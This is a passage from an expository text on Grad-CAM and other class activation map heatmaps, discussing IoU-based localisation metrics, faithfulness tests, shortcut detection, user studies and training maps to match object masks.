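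| Method | Birds, boxes | Birds, labels only | ImageNet, boxes | ImageNet, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 70.40 | 29.37 | 64.06 | 46.83 |
| TS-CAM | 89.52 | 39.17 | 66.75 | 6.48 |
| SAT | 91.33 | 70.24 | 70.12 | 66.17 |

Without boxes, CAM located fewer than half as many birds, and TS-CAM almost completely failed on ImageNet. The comparison changes both the choice of network and the threshold, so it does not show how much each contributed. The threshold probably mattered a great deal for CAM. When Choe and colleagues tested CAM with a ResNet at the end of training, using a threshold chosen from boxes, it still scored 63.0 on the birds under MaxBoxAccV2.

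Murtaza and colleagues replaced human boxes with approximate ones. A separate program proposed boxes, and the highest point of a classifier's CAM helped select the right one. CAM located 68.93% of the birds, almost as many as with human boxes, when the proposals came from a region proposal network, a model trained to find objects of any kind. CAM's score fell to 22.79% when the proposals came from an older method that requires no training, whose boxes were much less accurate.

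This is practical, but it still relies on some human annotation. The region proposal network learned what objects look like from human-drawn boxes in other datasets, and those boxes supplied the information about extent that image labels lack.

### Using IoU to judge an explanation

A localisation benchmark can reasonably require a heatmap to cover the whole object. But Draelos and Carin argue that IoU with a human mask must never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. An explanation should show what the model used, which may not be the object. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct heatmap highlights the tracks and has a low IoU with the train. A heatmap that wrongly highlighted the train would score higher.

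They make the same objection to asking people how well a heatmap matches an object, because those people are in effect estimating IoU by eye. They think a heatmap should instead be compared with the locations the model used. Nobody can mark these by hand, because anyone who already knew them would not need an explanation method.

In their tests, Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU on both networks, even though HiResCAM is exact for the cells of the last convolutional layer in those networks and Grad-CAM is not. The difference was larger for some classes, such as people, for which Grad-CAM on the ResNet reached 29.4% and HiResCAM 23.5%. As described earlier, averaging the gradients often enlarges the highlighted region, and a larger region can match the object better even if the network did not use the extra area.

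The argument depends on not knowing where the evidence is. Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial images in which only a coloured shape identified the class. A map that highlights something other than the shape is probably wrong, so its overlap with the shape gives information about faithfulness. Low coverage is still not necessarily a mistake, because part of the shape may be enough to recognise it.

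Draelos and Carin write that only a mathematical proof can establish that a method is faithful to a given type of model. Where their proof does not apply, the available evidence comes from experiments that change the image, such as deletion tests.

### Using IoU to judge a model

Draelos and Carin argue that IoU can serve a different purpose, evaluating the model, if the explanation method is known to be faithful. A high IoU then means that the model tends to use areas within the object, and a low one means that it tends to use the background or other objects. From the low IoUs of their HiResCAM maps, they conclude that their networks appear to make some use of the background and other objects.

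The claim about high values is largely sound. An IoU of 0.8 requires a precision of at least 0.8, so at least four fifths of the highlighted region lies on the object. Some doubt remains because a cell's receptive field can extend past the object, so a cell on the dog can also respond to the lawn beside it.

A low IoU is ambiguous. For a single image, the ResNet's average HiResCAM score of 29.1% could come from any of these combinations:

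| Precision | Coverage | What the map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.29 | part of the object and no background |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | part of the object and some background |
| 0.29 | 1.00 | the whole object and a large area around it |

A network that recognised every dog by its head and ignored the background could produce the top row. Its IoU would be low, but it would be wrong to infer that the network relied on the background.

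The results for individual classes also suggest that IoU depends on more than the model's use of background. These are the highest and lowest HiResCAM scores for the ResNet.

| Class | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Bus | 45.6 |
| Train | 43.0 |
| Motorbike | 41.3 |
| Bicycle | 15.7 |
| Potted plant | 15.0 |
| Chair | 12.6 |

Trains have the second-highest score of all 20 classes, although Draelos and Carin use trains and their tracks as an example of evidence outside the object. The lowest-scoring classes often have thin parts with background showing between them, which a coarse grid cannot follow. Buses and trains are large and compact, so shape and size probably explain part of the difference in scores. The network may also have used more background for chairs, but the scores cannot establish this.

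Choosing the threshold that gives the highest IoU can also add background to the highlighted region. By the rule described earlier for adding cells, adding an area that is one quarter dog and three quarters lawn raises an IoU of 0.29, because the area's ratio of object to background pixels is 0.33. That threshold would include the area even though it is mostly lawn and has low values in the map.

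Studies that use heatmaps to judge a model should report coverage and precision separately, at several thresholds. Precision may be low because the heatmap's large cells extend past the object's edge, rather than because the model relied on the background.

If the map is faithful, dividing the sum of its positive values outside the mask by the sum of all its positive values gives the share of positive evidence that comes from cells outside the object. This measure needs no threshold, but large cells and receptive fields still limit its accuracy. If the share is high, covering the background in the photograph and running the network again would show whether the output depends on the background.

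### What people outline and what people use

A human mask does not show which parts of an object people use to recognise it. Someone asked to outline a dog includes the tail and all four paws, but may have recognised the dog from its face before noticing them. If a network used exactly the same evidence as that person, a heatmap that accurately showed that evidence would still cover little of the mask.

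Comparing a network's evidence with a person's requires a record of what the person used. Researchers could show people a blurred photograph of a dog and let them sharpen small areas until they could name the breed. The sharpened area would probably be much smaller than the dog. It would also depend on the question, because a glimpse of fur may be enough to tell a dog from a car, while telling two terriers apart may require seeing the face.

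Selvaraju and colleagues took a network that answers questions about pictures and compared its Grad-CAM maps with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.136.

The value may be this low because the network relied on different evidence from the people, or because Grad-CAM showed the network's evidence inaccurately. People may also look at areas that do not affect their answer, and two people may look at different areas before giving the same answer. Judging how low 0.136 is would require knowing how well two people's maps agree.

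Records of human attention are a better reference than segmentation masks for testing whether a network recognises objects as people do, but a heatmap's agreement with them does not measure how faithfully it shows the network's evidence. If people identify a terrier by its face and the network identifies it by its coat, a faithful heatmap should differ from the human record.

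## What a partial map can and cannot explain

A user who sees a heatmap with a dog's head in red and its body in blue might draw any of the conclusions below about the model, each of which depends on something the heatmap does not show.

| Conclusion | What also has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model used the red area. | The values measure what each cell contributed, and the contribution came from the pixels under the colour. |
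| The model did not use the blue area. | Nothing important was too weak to show, counted against the class, or appeared in another cell. |
| The model relies on the head alone. | Without the head, the rest of the dog would not have been enough. |
| The model is right for the right reason. | What it used on the dog is a sound basis for the answer. |

### Red areas and a planted marker

In networks that end in global average pooling, Grad-CAM correctly shows how much each cell contributed, but not which pixels the contribution came from. In other networks, it can highlight the wrong cells, and deletion tests have given mixed results. A red area is a good first guess at what the model used, but it needs checking.

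One way to check is to plant the evidence, so that the researcher knows where it is. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, using 300 photographs of each. A second network had the same task, but every automobile in its training images had a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner. The photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels, so the square covers about 2.4% of each. The table shows how often each network was right and how often the highest point of the map fell on the square's usual position. (According to its preface, an AI model wrote the book from course notes that were also AI-written, but the code is public.)

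| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Grad-CAM peak in the corner | Saliency peak in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without squares | without squares | 86.5% | – | – |
| Without squares | with squares | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| With squares | with squares | 98.0% | 100% | 96% |
| With squares | without squares | 63.0% | 92% | 56% |

The second network's accuracy fell from 98% to 63% without the square, so the network clearly relied on it. Grad-CAM located the square in every image that had one, but the map also peaked in the empty corner in 92% of the images without one.

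Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, since the heatmaps exposed the shortcut even in pictures that did not contain it. That would be useful to someone checking a model, who doesn't know in advance what the shortcut is. A corner that turns red in picture after picture is a good reason to look for one. The empty corner may also have influenced the answer, if the network treated a missing square as a sign of a cat.

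For a single photograph, however, the same result is misleading, because a user would conclude that something in the corner's ordinary background supported the answer. The evidence there may also have been very weak, which scaling the heatmap would hide.

How the code finds the peak could also explain part of the result. If no cell has a positive value, the ReLU leaves a map of zeros. When several values tie for the maximum, NumPy, the Python library the book uses for arrays, returns the first position, which is the top left corner. If the code found the peak this way, it counted every blank map as a hit. Blank maps seem plausible for a network that has lost its main evidence, but Birchfield does not report how many there were. Repeating the experiment with the square in the bottom right corner would show whether this matters. Replacing the empty corner with the corner of another photograph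 would show whether the corner's contents affected the answer.

### Blue areas and filtered images

A blue part of the image can still affect the score, as the fur did in the nine-cell example. A cell can also be blue because it counted against the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues show this negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before computing the channel weights. The resulting map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the version of the example where the fur channel has a negative weight, the ordinary map is red only on the head. The reversed map is strongest on the two trunk cells farther from the head, and the legs have half that value.

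In a classifier with two classes, a map can even leave out all the evidence. Suppose the score for "tumour" is always 1, while the score for "healthy" is 3 for normal tissue and −2 when a tumour is present. The network separates the two classes perfectly, but nothing in the image changes the score for "tumour", so the heatmap for that class is blank.

In *A Sneak Attack on Segmentation of Medical Images*, Guan and Loew (2022) looked for evidence in the dark areas of real heatmaps. They trained six networks to recognise breast tumours in 622 regions cut from mammograms, 325 of which contained a tumour. They compared the Grad-CAM maps with outlines of the tumours using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. They averaged it over 256 thresholds, so even a good map scores well below 1.

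The maps for two networks, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, barely overlapped the tumours and instead highlighted the corners and outer areas. Both networks still classified about as well as the others.

To test how useful the highlighted areas were, Guan and Loew multiplied each image by its own heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1, so that red areas stayed bright and blue ones turned dark. They then trained a new copy of each network from scratch on the filtered images. For comparison, they trained another copy on images with everything outside the tumour blacked out. They masked healthy images with the outline of a randomly chosen tumour, so that the shape alone would not reveal which images contained tumours. The last three columns show the accuracy on images held back from training.

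| Network | Dice | Full images | Filtered by heatmap | Tumour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.435 | 85.6% | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.365 | 84.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% |
| NASNetMobile | 0.353 | 84.8% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.256 | 87.2% | 77.6% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.034 | 84.0% | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.030 | 87.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% |

A new network trained on the red areas of the heatmaps was almost 17 points less accurate than DenseNet121. If those areas had contained all of DenseNet121's evidence, the new network should have done about as well. Guan and Loew conclude that classification depends mainly on the tumour and that the dark regions of the heatmaps also contribute. They also blacked out the tumours and trained InceptionV3 on what was left. It reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with about 52% for answering "tumour" for every image.

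The conclusion is probably correct, but the evidence for it is indirect. A new network may learn from information in an area that the original network did not use. The dataset was also small. About 125 images were held back, so the drop for DenseNet121 amounts to 21 images, and uneven brightness may have made it harder to learn from the other 500 or so.

Accuracy on the filtered images fell even though two features of the test would raise it. The filter only dims most of the blue areas, so a network could still learn something from them. The shape of a heatmap may also reveal the first network's prediction.

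DenseNet121's heatmap may have been right about which feature-map cells mattered, since the standard version of this network ends in global average pooling. But a cell in the corner may have responded to a tumour in the middle. In that case, the heatmap would be red in the corner even though the important pixels were in the blue area. A more direct test would be to black out the tumour in the input images and measure how far the original network's score falls, without retraining it.

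### When the rest of the dog is enough

Even if the head supplies most of the score for "dog", the network may still predict "dog" without it. In the nine-cell example, the head cell accounts for 69% of the score of 1.51. Hiding the head would remove that cell's contribution and probably also the head channel's weak response in the cell below. The fur in the other five cells would still give a score of 3.2/9, or 0.36, and the network would still predict "dog" if no other class scored higher.

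The map accurately showed how the score for the original photograph was made up, but it can't show what the score would be without the head. To find that out, researchers have to hide parts of the dog. Covering only the head is not enough, because a large drop in the score could mean that it depends on the head alone or on the head and body together. The experiment needs four versions of each photograph. The table gives invented class scores for four ways a network might use a dog's head and body, with a background that always contributes 2.

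| How the network uses the dog | Intact | Head hidden | Body hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the head counts | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Head and body add up | 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| It needs both together | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the third row, hiding either part alone barely matters, so testing the parts one at a time would suggest that the network used neither. Hiding both shows that the dog was essential.

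A black patch can itself look like an object, so *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends blurring an area or filling it in from its surroundings. The body is larger than the head, so the experiment should include patches of equal size. It should record the class score and the final answer as well as the probability, which can stay near 1 while the score falls a long way. It should also use many photographs and more than one set of classes, because the body might be enough to tell a dog from a car but not a Pomeranian from another small breed.

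Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square to cover parts of one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the rest of the dog was not enough to outweigh the ball in the classifier's prediction. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining parts can still matter, because their classifier could respond to other parts of an object after they repeatedly hid some of it.

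Two methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues also produce wider maps from trained networks, but neither replaces the experiment. AdvCAM alters the image so that the classifier begins to use regions it had not used before. LPCAM groups the local features of a class before pooling and uses the groups to find parts such as the head, body and legs. Its results suggest that a network's features can contain information about the body that its final weights barely use. The existing classifier may therefore not use the body, though a classifier trained on those features perhaps could.

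Retraining on photographs with the dogs' heads hidden would not answer the question either, because it would show whether a network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies. Hide-and-Seek and similar training methods encourage that kind of learning.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap that marks an animal's head in red also doesn't show which feature of the head mattered. The network may have recognised the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the nose, and any of these would produce a red area in the same place. Innani and colleagues make this point about tissue samples. A heatmap can show where a model's evidence lies, but a pathologist wants to know whether the model responded to a feature such as the structure of the glands or to something else in the same spot.

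Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse heatmap does not explain why a network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They therefore multiply the enlarged heatmap by the much sharper image from Guided Backpropagation and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the tiger cat, the combined image highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. But the images from Guided Backpropagation barely depend on the class or the trained weights, so the stripes may stand out because they are strong edges in the photograph, whether or not they affected the score.

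Changing one property of the dog's head at a time gives better evidence of which properties the classifier uses. Turning the head grey removes its colour but leaves its shape. Blurring it removes fine texture but keeps the rough outline. Cutting it into small tiles and shuffling them keeps most of the colour and texture but destroys the arrangement of eyes, nose and ears. Any of these changes may lower the score only because the picture looks unfamiliar, so researchers should make the same change to another part of the dog for comparison.

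Another option is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Researchers collect example images of a concept, such as stripes, and measure how strongly the class score depends on that concept in the network's features. Innani and colleagues recommend such methods for questions about why a model gave its answer, but warn that badly chosen examples can produce a misleading explanation.

### Doctors, nurses and the right reason

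A map on the right object can reassure a user too easily, because the classifier may be relying on a misleading feature of that object. In the best-known case, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test.

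The Grad-CAM maps highlighted the person's face and hair. The network had also mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, and accuracy rose to 90%.

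Measuring the heatmap's overlap with the person would not have revealed the problem, since the face is part of the person. The map was useful because the researchers knew that a face is a poor basis for telling these professions apart, whereas a stethoscope or a uniform might be a reasonable one. For a network that identifies people, a map highlighting the face would have been a good sign.

The map highlighted faces and hair, but a network that had learned to recognise surgical caps could have produced a similar map. The errors and the make-up of the training data suggested that the network was using gender. Counting the men and women in the training images could have raised the same suspicion without a heatmap, but it would not have shown that the network had learned the pattern.

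The rise from 82% to 90% supports this diagnosis, but it does not measure how much the heatmap contributed. Selvaraju and colleagues say the 90% came from "a more balanced test set", so the two test sets may have differed. If the first was less balanced, the comparison probably understates the gain, because a model that relies on a stereotype is right more often when the images fit it.

Innani and colleagues use separate terms for the two questions. Causal validity means that changing the highlighted area changes the model's output. Causability means that an expert can use the explanation to form a meaningful causal understanding, for example because it agrees with established knowledge. The doctor and nurse maps may well have been causally valid, but they revealed a bad reason for the output. A map that highlights a plausible part of a tumour could look right to a pathologist even if covering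 that part didn't change the output.

### Whether heatmaps help people

In one study, Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers visualisations made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. The workers had to say which of the two each visualisation depicted. The study used 90 combinations of image and class, and nine people judged each visualisation. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation.

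The difference of almost 17 points shows that the heatmap added information about the class. But if workers had to choose between two answers, guessing would have been right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM would have been only about 11 points better than chance. The study tested Guided Backpropagation, a similar older method called Deconvolution, and each of them multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. It did not test the plain coloured heatmap that most papers print.

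The second study, on trust, compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. For each image, 54 workers saw one visualisation from each network and judged which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive values favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

The workers therefore preferred the better network even though both gave the same answers. They showed most of that preference with Guided Backpropagation, and adding Grad-CAM increased it by 0.27. Some workers may simply have preferred the picture that showed the object more clearly. Because every prediction was correct, the study cannot show whether heatmaps help people notice when a network is wrong.

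Grad-CAM heatmaps might make a classifier's mistakes harder to notice. Selvaraju and colleagues examined photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and found that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". A heatmap can help a researcher who already knows that the answer is wrong, for example by showing that the network named another object in the picture. But a user who doesn't know about the mistake might find the same map convincing.

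A stricter study would ask people who had seen heatmaps to predict the network's answers to new images, or to decide which of its answers to reject, and compare their performance with that of people who had seen none. If the first group did better, that would show they had learned something about the model from the maps. Eshghi and colleagues cite the Grad-CAM studies and the user studies of Debiased-CAM, a 2022 method for blurred or discoloured images, as evidence that explanations can help people judge how far to trust a model and perform better at a task. They also warn against relying on human preference, because an attractive map can be unfaithful to the model.

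In medicine, experts disagree about how important explanations are. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that considered accurate reference labels, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues take a middle position and call for studies of how pathologists use explanations in practice.

### Training the map to match the mask

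If partial maps are a problem, one could train the network to produce complete ones. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *CAMAL*, which stands for class activation map attention learning. During training, they compute a Grad-CAM map $H$ for every image, scaled from 0 to 1, and compare it with a mask $M$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{ij} H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}$$

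Here $\alpha$ is the map's average value on the object and $\beta$ is its average value on the background. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the map term. The network can lower this loss by making the map brighter on the object and darker on the background.

Hundal and colleagues treat the entire mask as the discriminative region, so the extra term rewards the network for highlighting the tail in the heatmap, even if two breeds differ only in their heads.

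The network can also improve the map without using any new evidence. In the nine-cell example, the map's average value on the dog is 0.24. Adding 1 to the fur channel's weight for every class raises this to 0.46 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the extra loss term would still reward the change. A network with large receptive fields can also improve the map by moving information about the head into the cells over the body.

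The experiments show how much a map can change while accuracy stays about the same. The comparison method, Prior, guides the map with rough object regions from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives the results for a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

| Network | IoU, Prior | IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, Prior | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 77.8 |
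| ConvNeXt | 3.8 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| EfficientNet | 4.4 | 71.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| ViT | 3.2 | 80.2 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Swin | 5.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| MaxViT | 4.8 | 74.0 | 94.3 | 94.1 |

For the last four networks, IoU rose by at least 66 points while accuracy fell slightly. The other two became more accurate. CAMAL also gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in most of the comparisons. For example, ResNet-18 rose from 73.9% to 78.2% on the breeds, though the ViT fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. A change in accuracy means the network is making different decisions, so training must have altered more than the heatmap. But it does not show that the network now uses the whole animal.

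Hundal and colleagues also ran deletion and restoration tests. Compared with Prior, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for deletion and 35.3% higher for restoration, so CAMAL's maps were better at identifying pixels that affected the output. But Prior's maps hardly overlapped the objects, so nearly any map that covered the animal would probably have done better. Hundal and colleagues report a similar advantage over ordinary training, which is a more relevant comparison, but in these tests each network still loses the pixels that its own map ranks highest.

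One could test whether the evidence changed by hiding the same parts of the same photographs from a network trained with CAMAL and an ordinarily trained one. If CAMAL made the network use more of the animal, hiding the body should lower its score more than the other network's. If it also made the network depend less on the background, hiding the background should lower its score less. If the two networks' scores fall by similar amounts in both tests, CAMAL has probably changed only the map.

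### What to state alongside a heatmap

Many of these uncertainties would be smaller if papers described their heatmaps fully. Eshghi and colleagues propose a minimal evaluation card for papers on CAM methods, and Innani and colleagues give similar advice for pathology. Together with the effects of enlargement described earlier, their recommendations suggest that a paper should state:

- the network and the exact layer, with the size of its grid
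- the class, and whether the map explains its score, its probability or its difference from another class
- how negative values were treated and how the map was scaled
- the threshold, and whether anyone used human masks to choose it
- how the software enlarged and aligned the map, and any cropping of the image
- any outside source of object outlines, such as a segmentation model
- the result of a perturbation test, including what replaced the hidden pixels

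Innani and colleagues also recommend a randomisation test and at least two explanation methods, one that uses gradients and one that changes the image. If the two methods disagree, the paper should say how, because the disagreement may come from a flaw in one method or from a case that an expert should review.

For the dog, such a description might read (with invented figures): "We computed Grad-CAM for the class 'Pomeranian' from the score before softmax, at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 (7 × 7 cells). We applied a ReLU, divided by the maximum, enlarged the map bilinearly with values at the cell centres, and highlighted everything above 20% of the maximum. Blurring the highlighted region lowered the score from 12 to 5, while blurring an equally large area of the body lowered it only to 11." A reader could then say that the score for this photograph depended much more on the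 head than on that part of the body.
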